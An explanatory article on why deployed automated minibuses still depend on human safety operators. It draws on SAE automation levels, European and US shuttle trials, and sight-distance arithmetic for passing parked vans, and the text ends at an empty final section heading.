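# Why deployed automated vehicles rely on human safety operators for hard driving decisions

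## What the vehicle does and what the person does

An automated minibus travelling along a campus road at about the speed of a bicycle comes up behind a parked delivery van. Its sensors detect the van and the minibus stops. A safety operator on board watches the system and can stop the vehicle or take control. She looks past the van, switches to manual mode, steers around it with a controller and then switches the automation back on. *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* (Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues, 2024) lists this situation among the causes of manual driving in a six-month trial at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

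An automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road without a driver, was at work before and after the van. At the van, a person chose what to do and did it. Minibus trials usually keep that person on board, while companies such as Waymo and Tesla also employ people in control rooms. The reason is much the same everywhere. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, report that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot realistically handle every traffic situation that a driver in the vehicle can. Working out which decisions fall to the software and which to the person requires dividing driving into its parts.

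### Route, manoeuvre, steering and braking

The usual division of driving comes from SAE International, an engineering association that issues vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, separates strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort is choosing manoeuvres, such as whether and when to overtake, change lanes or slow down. Operational effort is making the split-second steering and braking corrections that keep a vehicle in its lane. J3016 groups tactical and operational effort, together with watching the road, as the "dynamic driving task", which excludes strategic effort.

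Dynamic routing means choosing or changing the route during service, for instance to collect a passenger who has just booked. It is strategic, so it lies outside the driving task, although SAE International notes that a fleet's software may well automate it. A minibus that reroutes itself for every booking may be no better at passing a van than one on a fixed timetable.

Obstacle avoidance means steering around an object and continuing. It requires a tactical choice about whether and when to pass, and then the steering to carry it out. Stopping for an obstacle is much simpler because the system only has to detect the object and brake. A maker's claim that its vehicle "handles obstacles" could mean either, but only avoidance includes the step that the safety operator performed at the van. SAE International classifies the correction for a sudden obstacle, such as a last-moment swerve, as operational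 rather than tactical.

Some vehicles follow a fixed virtual path, a line recorded in the map in advance, and do not leave it by themselves. Engineers set the vehicle's position in the lane and most of its manoeuvres before it carries passengers. On the road, the software mostly decides when to go, slow down or stop.

### What makes a decision hard

A driving decision is hard when it requires predicting what other people will do, departing from a traffic rule, or judging risk. Passing the parked van may require all three. Its driver could be about to open the door or pull away, the minibus might have to cross a solid centre line, and somebody has to decide how much clear road is enough before the minibus moves into the oncoming lane.

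A hard decision in this sense is different from a task that is difficult to engineer. Keeping a vehicle within a few centimetres of a line is difficult to engineer but involves no hard decision. By contrast, SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A person looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. Almost anyone could make that decision, but it requires a judgement of risk that the system in the example could not make.

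The distinction matters when reading trial records because most of them count interventions. An intervention is any act by a person that changes what the system would have done, from pressing "go" to driving by hand. In Charlotte, the operator also took over when the minibus lost its positioning or mobile signal, and drove by hand until the signal returned and automated mode could resume. Golchin and colleagues log these takeovers in the same data as the trip around a stationary vehicle. Takeovers for signal loss are evidence of how reliable the equipment is, but they reveal very little about judgement in traffic, so a total that includes both kinds of intervention cannot show how many hard decisions people made.

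### Who must act when the system cannot

SAE International grades driving automation features from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation wherever a person could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for vehicles now on the road, and they differ in who must act when the system cannot.

At Level 2, the driver must take over immediately when something goes wrong. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and notice problems herself, as the system may not warn her.

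At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, and alerts a person with a request to intervene when it reaches a limit. Until then, the person may look away but has to stay able to respond. After the request, the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" while the person takes over.

At Level 4 nobody has to act, because the system must be capable of bringing the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A system that can do this on only some roads within its design conditions, and needs a person on others, is still Level 3. The current edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new plain-language descriptors that make the same distinction. They say a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction at Level 3, while human driving is "not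 needed to mitigate risk" at Level 4. SAE International adds that these descriptors are not the definitions.

Level 3 and Level 4 both apply only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. One example in the 2021 edition is a vehicle designed to drive only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A short disturbance, such as a stretch of faded lane markings, does not automatically put the vehicle outside its domain, because the system may have other ways to keep its position.

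Fallback means that a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop when the system cannot continue. SAE International applies the term when a failure affects the driving or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. It calls the safe stop a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. To reach it, the vehicle may stop in its lane, move to the hard shoulder or even return to the depot.

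Within that range, Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the stop a system can achieve in its present state from the stop one should expect, given the vehicle and its surroundings. The 2021 definition describes the achievable stop, though people often mean the expected one. For example, a system with a damaged sensor may be able to do no better than stop on a blind bend. On the Stanford reading, a Level 4 feature that does this has failed, because it has not achieved the expected stop. Someone assessing a service should therefore ask where its vehicles stop as well as whether they stop.

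Level 4 requires a vehicle to stay safe without a person's help, but not to complete its trip without it. SAE International describes a vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks inside its operational design domain, cannot find a way past and receives a new path from a person elsewhere. That vehicle is still Level 4. A minibus that stopped safely behind every parked van and waited for help could also be Level 4.

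A vehicle's automation level is a poor guide to how it operates day to day. Golchin and colleagues write that minibuses designed for Level 4 often operate at Level 3 because an attendant still has to handle some situations. They are right about the attendant, but under SAE International's 2021 standard, a level reflects the manufacturer's design intention, so having a test driver on board does not turn a Level 4 feature into a lower one. The feature would be Level 3 if its design relied on the attendant for the fallback. If the attendant only gets the minibus moving again after a safe stop, the feature remains Level 4. While the attendant steers around an obstacle by hand, no automation above Level 0 is engaged. SAE International also acknowledges that no complete set of tests can verify a level, so "Level 4" on a data sheet is the manufacturer's account of what the system is meant to do.

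### On board, or in a control room

Three human roles recur, and they differ in what the person sees, what she can command and how fast she has to be.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can command | What she must do within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator on board | The street itself, and the state of the system on a screen | Stop, go, manual mode, then steering and speed | Notice a wrong movement and stop it, perhaps with no alert |
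| Remote assistance | Camera images and other vehicle data on monitors | An answer to a question, approval of a manoeuvre, a new path | Nothing on which safety depends, if the design works as intended |
| Remote driving | Live images and vehicle data on monitors | Steering, acceleration, braking, gears | Everything a driver at the wheel must do, over a data link |

The safety operator, also called a steward, attendant or safety driver in trials, has two different jobs. While an automated minibus is moving, she watches the road and stays ready to intervene, much like a Level 2 driver, whatever level the manufacturer has assigned to the vehicle. Once the minibus has stopped behind an obstacle such as a van, she works out how to proceed, usually with time to look around. Logs can record either job as "manual control".

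In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a request from the vehicle or suggests a path, while the system keeps steering and braking. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) makes the same distinction, with the system receiving help with a particular event but staying responsible for the driving task. The roadworks and the empty bag are both examples. Because the vehicle can wait, a slow answer should cause a delay without affecting safety, but a wrong answer could affect safety because the system may act on it. Remote assistance has become a job with its own training. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published voluntary guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants. AVSC (2026) describes remote assistance as an important operational function for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

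In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle. SAE International states that this is not driving automation. The remote driver watches for hazards and can overrule the system, but every image and command must first cross a wireless network. Shi and colleagues distinguish driving a whole trip remotely, with no automated driving system active, from event-based remote driving, in which a person takes over for one stretch and then returns the driving to the system. A passenger might not be able to tell event-based remote driving from remote assistance, because in both the vehicle stops for a van in its way, pauses and goes around it.

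The difference matters when the system fails. If the design relies on a remote person to take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, the feature is Level 3 under SAE International's rules, even if everyone in the vehicle is a passenger.

SAE International's definition allows a "remote driver" to sit inside the vehicle if she is away from the driver's seat and its controls, which could include an attendant steering a minibus with a portable controller. Most other definitions place the remote driver outside the vehicle, which is clearer. Shi and colleagues take from earlier work the term "remote intervention" for releasing a vehicle to start or continue, ordering a safe stop or switching the system off. This fits neither remote role well, because the person neither advises the system nor steers, but she can still be making the entire hard decision when she presses "go" at a blind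 junction.

### Built, switched on, permitted, used

A list of a vehicle's functions does not show who makes the decisions on a given street. A function can be in any of four states, and evidence that it has reached one does not show that it has reached the next.

- Built: the developer has made the function and shown it working, at least in tests.
- Switched on: the function is active in the configuration of this particular vehicle.
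- Permitted on this road: the law, the permit and the approval for the route allow the vehicle to use it here.
- Used in service: the system performs the function on trips with passengers, without a person doing it instead.

A vehicle's specifications can show the gap between what it is able to do and what it is configured to do. The Charlotte minibus could reach 45 miles per hour, but it was configured to go no faster than 12 during the trial, on a route with a speed limit of 20. Permission is also separate from technical ability, and it is not part of the SAE levels. SAE International would still classify a car as Level 5 if it could drive on every road in the United States but stopped at the Canadian border only for legal reasons.

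Suppose a minibus maker writes software, here called Van Pass, that recognises a stationary vehicle, checks the oncoming lane, leaves the recorded path, passes the vehicle and returns. The maker films it working on a closed track. A city then leases three of the minibuses, which arrive with Van Pass disabled in the configuration. A year later the maker enables it on one of them, but the approval for the route covers only the recorded path, so the minibus still stops behind parked vans. The authority then extends the approval to one wide street. However, the operating manual requires the safety operator to switch to manual mode behind any stationary vehicle, so she drives around the van before Van Pass can begin. The film from the test track is still accurate, but a person has made every one of these passes in the city's service.

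## Finding out which functions are built and which are used

AVENUE, an EU-funded project that ended in October 2022, put automated minibuses from the French manufacturer Navya into public transport in Geneva, Lyon, Luxembourg and Copenhagen. The project published announcements of what it had demonstrated and a technical assessment in which the companies running the vehicles described what still went wrong. Comparing the two helps show how broadly the word "demonstrated" can be used.

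### AVENUE's claims beside its technical assessment

According to *Autonomous Vehicles to Evolve to a New Urban Experience*, a summary on the European Commission's CORDIS website for research results, the AVENUE project "successfully demonstrated key innovations, including dynamic routing" and on-demand, door-to-door services. The summary describes the vehicles as Level 4 and credits a remote monitoring system with letting one operator oversee several of them. AVENUE's own website lists "Level 4 seamless operation" beside totals of 19 minibuses, 11 sites, 80,000 km and 60,000 passengers. The distance averages about 4,200 km per minibus and is not divided into automatic and manual driving.

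The technical assessment, however, found that nobody could cancel or change a trip through the booking system once it had begun. The fleet platform, the software that matched bookings to vehicles, could not control a minibus's route. Safety operators had to overtake parked vehicles by hand and watch the areas that the sensors missed. The law also required an operator on board every minibus on open roads, so the remote monitoring system did not replace them.

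Some claims are true but easy to misread. AVENUE lists routes with roundabouts and heavy car traffic among its achievements. Near Lyon, one minibus crossed a roundabout that carries more than 40,000 vehicles a day. As it approached, it sent a request to the traffic-light controller, and the lights at the other entries turned red one after another until it had passed. The minibus therefore did not have to judge a gap in the traffic, which is the hard decision at a roundabout. A city without such lights could not expect the same result from the same vehicle.

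The assessors sent a list of technical obstacles from an earlier phase of the project to experts at the four transport operators: Keolis in Lyon, TPG in Geneva, Sales-Lentz in Luxembourg and Autonomous Mobility (also known as Holo) in Copenhagen. The experts rated the relevance of each obstacle from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (very relevant), and the assessors used the average ratings to prepare interviews. They interviewed the transport operators about running the vehicles, and then Navya and the provider of the fleet platform about the software link between their systems.

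This method is good at finding problems but poor at measuring them. A rating of 5 means an expert thinks an obstacle matters for deployment. A city cannot learn from it whether operators steered around parked cars twice a day or twice an hour. With only four companies, one awkward route can also shift an average a lot. All four were partners in the project and had some reason to speak well of it, so their complaints are more credible than their praise.

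The assessors acknowledge improvements. Early in the project, the minibuses stopped driving in rain, wind or snow, and their estimated position could be wrong by two or three metres. By the end, an internet-based correction service had improved positioning, although heavy rain and snow still disturbed the sensors. The software detected overtaking vehicles better and could distinguish objects by their speed and direction. The minibuses also exchanged data with traffic lights, broke down less often and accepted on-demand trips. These improvements are useful, but none of them enables a minibus to get around a van blocking its lane.

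### How the mission queue blocked shared rides

Navya's software treated each trip as a "mission", an order to take the minibus from one stop to another. A booking passed through these steps:

1. A passenger requests a ride in an app, and the fleet platform turns the request into a mission.
2. The platform sends the mission to Navya's servers, which check it and pass it to the minibus.
3. The mission joins a queue. In the older mode it waits among missions that Navya's own system has created. In a newer "partner mode" the queue holds only missions from the fleet platform.
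4. While the mission is waiting, the transport company can still remove it.
5. Once the minibus starts the mission, it carries on to the end. Nobody can cancel it, replace it or add a stop on the way.

The last step prevented shared rides. Suppose Anna boards at a hospital gate to go to the far car park. Two minutes later Ben, who is waiting at a stop on her route, books a ride to the same car park. A shared taxi would stop for him, but here his mission joins the queue behind Anna's. The minibus has room for 15 people, yet it drives past him, drops her off and then comes back for him.

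The experts called this the key limitation for shared rides, but the minibus had others. It could not detect that a passenger had entered, so it could not determine when to close the doors and leave. It also could not check whether the person boarding was the one who had booked, or whether the right person had got off. An operator on board can see all of this. A vehicle could have all these gaps and still drive well, because they have nothing to do with steering or braking.

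*Introducing automated shuttles in the public transport of European cities*, by Horschutz Nemoto, Jaroudi and Fournier, describes AVENUE's first 18 months, when every minibus followed a fixed route at 11 to 18 km/h. On-demand service was still a goal, and the planned example was Belle-Idée, a hospital estate in Geneva.

Navya later rebuilt the software for Belle-Idée. Its engineers mapped the estate's 9.2 km of roads and replaced the single recorded path with a network of prepared segments, from which the minibus assembled a route for each trip. Passengers boarded at about 73 virtual stops. Navya says the new system could also add or cancel missions and reroute a minibus during service, while blocking any change that would force a dangerous manoeuvre. The company dates this work to the project's final year, after a 2021 update that had added only basic on-demand functions.

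Both accounts could be accurate if the interviews came before the last software release, and the experts did mention forthcoming software that would override a running mission. However, the assessors still said in their conclusions that started missions could not be cancelled or overwritten, and they recommended more work on flexible routing. Most likely, AVENUE did demonstrate routes built from prepared segments at Belle-Idée, but its transport companies did not yet have a dependable shared service. "Dynamic routing" is a reasonable name for what happened at Belle-Idée, though a transit agency in another city would probably take the term to include picking up Ben.

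### What a minibus does with an object on its path

Operators had to overtake parked vehicles because these minibuses follow a fixed virtual path, and a safety function stops them if they stray too far from it. To prepare a route, engineers first drive it by hand at about one metre per second while laser scanners (LIDAR) record the surroundings. They then delete parked cars and pedestrians from the recording, smooth the driving line and add instructions for each stretch, such as the speed, the priority rule and the places to stop.

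When the scanners detect an object on the path, the minibus slows down. It follows a slow-moving object, such as a cyclist, at a distance. If the object stays where it is, the minibus stops in front of it and waits. A pedestrian soon walks on, but a parked van can block the path for much longer. The software has no other path to follow, so the operator drives around the van by hand. She must then line the minibus up with the original path to within centimetres before automatic mode will start again.

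Navya made some progress on this during AVENUE. Its minibuses still had no general ability to overtake, but they could steer around small objects and badly parked vehicles that stuck out into the lane, up to a maximum sideways distance set by engineers. That limit might let a minibus pass a car with two wheels on the pavement, but not a delivery van in the middle of the lane. A 2022 data sheet could therefore truthfully list the overtaking of static obstacles even though operators still drove the minibus around parked vans by hand.

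### The Koppl trial

In an early road trial, the non-profit organisation Salzburg Research ran a Navya Arma on a 1.4 km public route in Koppl, an Austrian village ten kilometres east of Salzburg, from April to November 2017. The vehicle completed 240 drives, covered 341 km and carried 874 passengers at no more than 16 km/h. After each drive, the operators noted any problems and how they had solved them.

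| What happened | Possible causes | What the operator did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minibus stopped for an obstacle | Vehicles parked at the roadside or at bus stops | Drove around it by hand, then restarted automatic mode | Frequent |
| The minibus stopped for no apparent reason | Branches, false detections, poor positioning, reflections from water, heavy rain or snow | Restarted automatic mode or, if that failed, drove to a safe place | Frequent |
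| The minibus failed to detect another road user | Vehicles moving faster than 30 km/h, blind spots, coarse LIDAR resolution | Stopped the minibus and took over | Frequent |
| Other road users could not tell what the minibus would do | Planned or unexplained stops, drivers giving up their priority | Used hand signals where possible; the rear screen also showed messages | Frequent |
| Automatic mode would not restart | Minibus off its path, software problems | Drove to a safe place, restarted the system or contacted Navya | Several drives |

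Salzburg Research did not sell minibuses, so it is a more neutral source than a manufacturer. But Navya did not give it access to the vehicle's driving data, so "frequent" is an impression from operators' notes and can't be converted into a rate per kilometre. About 70% of the drives took place in sunny or slightly cloudy weather, so the trial provides little evidence about regular service in winter.

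The missed road users are the most serious entry in the table. When the minibus failed to detect a car approaching at more than 30 km/h, the operator had to notice the car and stop the minibus herself.

Some human decisions do not appear in the table as problems. The minibus could not turn left at a priority road by itself, so engineers programmed it to stop before the turn. The operator checked the traffic and triggered the turn when it was safe. She did the same when the minibus left a bus stop or entered a priority road from a side road. Because everything worked as planned, a log of faults would not include these cases, even though a person made the hard decision each time.

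### The EZ10 in Virginia

EasyMile, another French manufacturer, makes the EZ10 minibus. *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of a third-generation EZ10 in Fairfax County, Virginia, from October 2020 to May 2021. The minibus ran between a metro station and a shopping district, four hours a day from Monday to Thursday. The researchers fitted five cameras and reviewed the video around each event in EasyMile's monthly reports.

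They separated three kinds of event that many trials combine. In an emergency stop, the system braked hard enough to slide an unbelted passenger off a seat. In a soft stop, the operator stopped the minibus more gently. In a "circumvention", the operator steered by hand around an obstacle, such as a double-parked car. Soft stops were the most common per mile, followed by circumventions, then emergency stops.

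Over the seven months, emergency stops appeared to become rarer, while soft stops and circumventions appeared to become more common. Operators had learned where the minibus was likely to brake hard and were stopping it first. Much of the drop in emergency stops may therefore have come from the operators, so counting only those stops could make the automation seem to have improved more than it did.

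Oncoming traffic, parked vehicles and pedestrians were the most common known causes of these events, but the reviewers could not identify a cause for many others. They classed 41 events as safety-critical, none of which was a crash. The minibus averaged about 6 to 8 miles per hour, although its maximum was 12 and the speed limit was 25. The pandemic may also have reduced traffic, so these figures may not reflect the route's most difficult conditions.

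Hong and colleagues concluded that the EZ10, which EasyMile advertised as capable of Level 4 under certain conditions, was not yet operating at that level on moderately complex routes. EasyMile could fairly object that the project chose a route passengers needed, with more traffic and complexity than a typical EasyMile service, and that a Level 4 claim covers only the vehicle's operational design domain. But the finding is still useful to a transit agency, because the streets where people need a bus may lie outside that domain.

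A specification sheet would not have settled the matter. A fact sheet on the second-generation EZ10 from Transport for NSW, the transport agency of New South Wales, Australia, lists an on-demand mode in which the route may change as other customers make requests, which is what Ben needed. The sheet mentions "obstacle avoidance" only as an example, alongside emergency stops, of incidents that staff can monitor and manage, so it does not establish that the minibus steers around obstacles by itself.

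### What the European pilots had in common

Koppl and Fairfax were single routes. *Automated Buses in Europe* (Hagenzieker, Boersma and colleagues, 2021), an inventory compiled at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, lists 131 pilots and projects in 20 European countries up to early 2021. The EZ10 appeared in 61 of them and the Navya Arma in 38, so much of what European cities saw of automated buses depended on how these two models behaved.

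A steward was mandatory in every project except the ParkShuttle in Rotterdam, which ran on a closed track. The inventory also lists two private trials without a steward, in Oslo and Salzburg. Of the 92 pilots that reported an operating speed, 78% averaged less than 21 km/h. Of the 95 that reported a route length, 46% had routes shorter than 1.5 km.

These figures count projects, so a short trial has the same weight as a service that ran for years. They also don't measure how much the stewards did. One steward may have spent the day answering passengers' questions while another drove around parked cars every few minutes. Hagenzieker and colleagues found detailed documentation for only 34% of the pilots, so outsiders had little chance of learning how the minibuses ran in the rest.

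The researchers attribute the low speeds and short routes mainly to legislation and argue that countries should give automated buses more freedom. In Koppl, the law did cap the minibus's speed at 20 km/h and require a trained operator. But a looser permit would not have enabled the minibus to pass a parked car or detect a fast-moving one. Legal and technical limits often exist together, so removing one may only expose the other.

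### Why the same minibus can be called Level 2 and Level 4

Manufacturers and researchers have assigned different SAE levels to these vehicles. Navya advertised the minibus in Koppl as Level 5, but Salzburg Research rated it Level 3 at most, and Level 2 in some situations. In Virginia, the team planned from the start to run a minibus advertised as Level 4 as though it were Level 2. More recently, researchers who compared a Navya minibus with a diesel bus in the German town of Lauenburg wrote that all current automated shuttles in public transport run under human supervision and correspond to Level 2.

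The sources disagree partly because they rated different things. The manufacturers rated their designs, whereas the Lauenburg researchers described the service, in which a person supervises the vehicle. AVENUE's assessors relied on the law, writing that the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, limited automated vehicles to Level 3 because a driver had to be able to control them.

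Stopping behind parked vans is compatible with Level 4, so it does not settle the dispute. The vehicles that the minibus missed in Koppl are stronger evidence for Level 2, because a person who has to watch for cars that the system fails to detect is doing the work of a Level 2 driver. Level 2 was therefore a fair description of how the minibus performed in those situations, even if Navya had designed it for a higher level.

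### The position in 2025 and 2026

The road records from Koppl, AVENUE and Virginia date from 2017 to 2022, so they are historical evidence. Some newer publications also rely on older data. The Lauenburg researchers analysed more than 12 million data points, collected between November 2020 and April 2021, and found that the minibus travelled at about half the average speed of the diesel bus. They removed known stretches of manual driving, so the result describes the automation when it was working and does not measure how often a person had to help.

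The law and the vehicles have changed since then. The EU adopted approval rules for automated driving systems in 2022. French and German law now separates approval of the vehicle from authorisation of a service in a particular area, which makes it easier for outsiders to see what a minibus may do on a given street. Navya connected its software to a new minibus from the French manufacturer Bluebus in 2023 and tested it without a driver on board. It planned to bring the minibus to market in 2025.

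EasyMile now advertises a "fully driverless option" for the EZ10, with entirely remote supervision under specified conditions. A reporter for Verdict, a technology news site, rode in one at the company's private test site in Toulouse and saw no drivers. The company's head of communications said the shuttles' first response to danger is to stop. Removing the onboard operator is progress, but it does not show that the vehicle can get past a parked van, and someone may still have to help it remotely.

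The claim that every current shuttle amounts to Level 2 is therefore too broad. It fits services in which an operator must watch the road throughout, and it remains a sensible starting assumption for a minibus with such an operator on board. But a vehicle that can reach a safe stop with nobody supervising the driving is not Level 2, even if it still needs people for its hard decisions.

### Questions to put to a project

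A city official or reporter can learn more from a few specific questions than from the advertised level:

- When did this vehicle last perform the function with passengers on board, on which street, and did anyone touch the controls?
- Is the function enabled in the software version now running on this vehicle?
- Does the approval for this route allow the vehicle to leave its recorded path?
- What must the operator do when a parked van blocks the lane?
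- If a second passenger books during a trip, can the vehicle change its route to collect him?
- How many times per 100 km did a person press "go", stop the vehicle or steer it, with each counted separately?
- Who outside the company has seen the driving logs behind those figures?

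## Why a function that exists is left switched off

A city may learn that its automated minibus does not use existing software for passing parked vans. The vehicle may not be able to detect or predict enough, nobody may have shown the function to be safe on that route, the authority may not have allowed it, or it may save too little money. Knowing the reason helps the city choose a remedy, since a better sensor would not help if only a permit were missing.

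### Seeing far enough to pass a parked van

Passing a van on a two-lane street usually means driving in the oncoming lane. Suppose the minibus needs 30 m of that lane to pull out, pass and pull back in at a steady 15 km/h, and an oncoming car drives at 50 km/h without braking. The minibus takes 7.2 seconds to cover its 30 m, and the car covers 100 m in that time, so about 130 m of road ahead has to be empty when the minibus pulls out. That distance leaves no margin, because the car would arrive just as the minibus left the lane.

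The distance is the length of the manoeuvre times one plus the ratio of the car's speed to the minibus's, here 30 × (1 + 50/15). It depends heavily on the two speeds.

| Minibus | Oncoming car | Time in the oncoming lane | Clear road needed, without margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 15 km/h | 50 km/h | 7.2 s | 130 m |
| Steady 15 km/h | 30 km/h | 7.2 s | 90 m |
| Steady 25 km/h | 50 km/h | 4.3 s | 90 m |
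| From a standstill to 15 km/h, gaining 1 m/s each second | 50 km/h | 9.3 s | 159 m |
| Steady 5 km/h | 50 km/h | 21.6 s | 330 m |

The last row is close to how some operators drive by hand. Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, interviewed three shuttle manufacturers and two experienced operators, one based in Minnesota and one in Virginia. The Virginia operator gave the shuttle's speed as 3 miles per hour (about 5 km/h) in manual mode and 13 in automatic mode. By the arithmetic above, he would need 330 m of empty road at the manual speed. Few town streets offer that much, yet operators steer around parked vehicles all the time, probably because oncoming drivers slow down when they see a minibus creeping around a van. Operators in Virginia also learn to use hand gestures to sort out such encounters. An engineer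 who has to show that software is safe cannot easily assume that other drivers will cooperate.

Good sensors can reach 130 m. *WATonoBus* (Bhatt, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a research minibus at the University of Waterloo in Canada whose radar has a range of up to 250 m. But the van itself blocks the view. Suppose traffic drives on the right and the minibus, with a sensor in the middle of its front, has stopped 3 m behind the van. The van's left side is 1 m to the left of the sensor, and the middle of the oncoming lane is 3 m to the left. A straight line from the sensor past the van's rear corner reaches the middle of that lane 9 m ahead, and the van hides the middle of the lane beyond that point. Stopping 10 m back would extend the view to 30 m. Putting a sensor on the front left corner would also improve the view. So would edging out, but the minibus would have to leave its recorded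 path to do that.

Stopping requires far less. The WATonoBus speed controller calculates the braking it needs as the square of the speed divided by twice the distance available. At 15 km/h, gentle braking of 1.2 m/s² stops a vehicle in about 7 m. A sensor that is adequate for stopping behind the van may therefore be inadequate for passing it. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a shuttle that could not go around roadside vehicles or construction sites, partly because it had no real-time path planning and partly because its short-range sensors left it at risk of hitting a car from the other lane on a narrow street.

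A system can also detect an object without being able to predict what it will do next. After stopping for traffic, the same shuttle could not start again by itself because it could not interpret vehicles approaching from the side, so the operator decided when to go. The Virginia operator had a similar task at mid-block crosswalks. State law requires drivers to yield to a person waiting to cross, but the system could not distinguish someone waiting from someone just standing on the pavement. The programmers had the shuttle slow slightly before each of these crosswalks, which gave the operator time to look and press the soft-stop button.

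When poor sensing or prediction is the real reason a function is left switched off, operators tend to intervene at the same bends, junctions and crossings regardless of who is on duty, and more often where parked vehicles or walls block the view.

### False alarms and lost positions

Rain, snow and leaves produce reflections that software can mistake for solid objects. The Virginia operator said that in heavy rain the vehicle may treat the drops as obstacles and be unable to drive automatically. One manufacturer told Morris and colleagues that steam and exhaust can confuse laser scanners. Bhatt and colleagues describe a 29-day, 365 km trial of a driverless shuttle at Aalto University in Finland, in which snowflakes, heavy rain and flying leaves caused frequent emergency stops.

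If a minibus can only stop for obstacles, a false detection causes a jolt and a delay. If it can also steer around them, mistaking a snowflake for an obstacle could send it towards the oncoming lane. Enabling obstacle avoidance therefore makes false detections more dangerous, even if they are no more frequent.

Developers can filter out some false alarms. The WATonoBus software removes points that look like raindrops or snowflakes from the laser data, then compares the laser and radar detections to remove false ones from either. But a filter strict enough to remove all the snow may also remove a real object. Developers face the same choice with braking. To avoid erratic behaviour, Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

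Position errors also matter more away from the recorded path. A minibus passing a van with half a metre to spare has no room for the errors of two or three metres that AVENUE's vehicles showed early on. When satellite positioning fails, WATonoBus estimates its position from lamp posts, building walls and kerbs. It uses this estimate only to come to a safe stop, so the team evidently did not consider it good enough for continuing the trip.

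In a project with this problem, the operating manual often requires the operator to drive by hand in certain weather or on certain stretches of road. If the function is used on dry days but switched off when it rains, the permit is unlikely to be the cause.

### What someone has to check before a vehicle leaves its path

A fixed path has the great advantage that engineers can inspect all of it. The manufacturers in Morris and colleagues' interviews described checking satellite reception, the slope and condition of the road, nearby structures, traffic and pedestrian patterns, and junction layout and signal timing. On a short loop they can do this metre by metre, and the vehicle then passes the same kerbs, turns and blind corners on every trip.

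The work grows quickly once the vehicle can choose its route. A minibus that drives freely requires more work than one that always serves the same six stops in the same order on a 1.4 km loop with four crossroads, even if both use the same streets.

| What needs checking | Fixed loop | Free movement on the same streets |
|---|---|---|
| Ways through the four crossroads | 4 | 48 (four entries and three exits at each) |
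| Trips from one stop to another | 6 | 30 (six starting points, five destinations each) |
| Positions on the road, one per metre | 1,400 | 9,800 (up to 3 m sideways, in half-metre steps) |

The first two rows concern dynamic routing, and the last concerns obstacle avoidance. None of them includes other traffic, which can create many different situations at any position or turn.

Engineers don't have to check every trip separately. Once each piece of road is safe, software can join the pieces together, which is roughly what Navya did at Belle-Idée. With about 73 stops, the estate has 5,256 possible trips from one stop to another, and no team would have tested them all. Joining checked pieces makes routing more manageable than that number suggests. It helps much less with obstacle avoidance, because a van can park anywhere and engineers cannot prepare a separate piece of road for every possible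 position.

Inspections also go out of date. During the Rochester study, roadworks reduced one street on the shuttle's route to a single lane, temporarily closed another to all traffic except the shuttle, and removed the shoulder lane from a third. A fixed route makes it fairly easy to find the stretch that needs a new inspection. A larger network would have more such stretches, and software that takes the vehicle off its path would have to handle roadworks that nobody had inspected.

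Simulation and track tests can cover many combinations of conditions, but showing safety from road mileage alone would take far more driving than a minibus trial provides. Many projects therefore enable the function only in places they have checked. A maker that enables passing on one named street, or needs a site visit before it can add a stop, probably has software that works but too little evidence that it is safe elsewhere.

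### A permit for one route and a person on board

When an authority approves a minibus for one route with an operator on board, it has assessed that arrangement. It may have seen no evidence about the next street, or about the same street with the vehicle moving into the oncoming lane. To add either, the transport company may have to submit new evidence and wait for a decision. Leaving the function off can be easier, especially during a trial that lasts only a few months.

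A vehicle may still be required to carry a safety operator after it no longer technically needs one. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) describes studies in Germany with an EasyMile minibus that researchers refitted with their own software and sensors. The software performs all the driving functions, and the safety operator is on board because German law requires one.

A visitor can test a legal explanation by watching the operator. An operator who is on board only because the law requires it should have almost nothing to do with the driving. If she takes the controls behind every parked van, the permit is not the only obstacle. The visitor can also ask whether the same vehicle, with the same software, passes vans by itself on private land, where fewer permits apply.

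### Little to gain while the operator is there

Suppose an operator drives around six parked vehicles in an eight-hour shift, taking two minutes each time. Software that did this for her would free twelve minutes of her attention, or 2.5% of the shift, but it would save no wages because she would still be on board for everything else. The maker would have to pay for development, testing and approval, and the new function would expose passengers to the risk of a head-on collision. As long as somebody has to be on board anyway, it is reasonable to let her drive around the parked vehicles.

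Automating a rare manoeuvre can be worth almost nothing for years, then become the most valuable function on the list when a company wants to remove the operator. Those twelve minutes may then be the last reason to keep a paid person on board, and automating them could save a full wage on every vehicle.

This explanation rests on incentives, and direct evidence for it is thin. A supplier with no plan to remove the operator has little commercial reason to finish the software that lets the vehicle pass vans. When asked what had to improve, the manufacturers in Morris and colleagues' interviews spoke about sensors, software and public awareness. They did expect the operator's job to move gradually off the vehicle and eventually disappear, which is when the incentive would appear. A city can ask its supplier when it plans to remove the operator.

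### Is the law or the technology the main cause?

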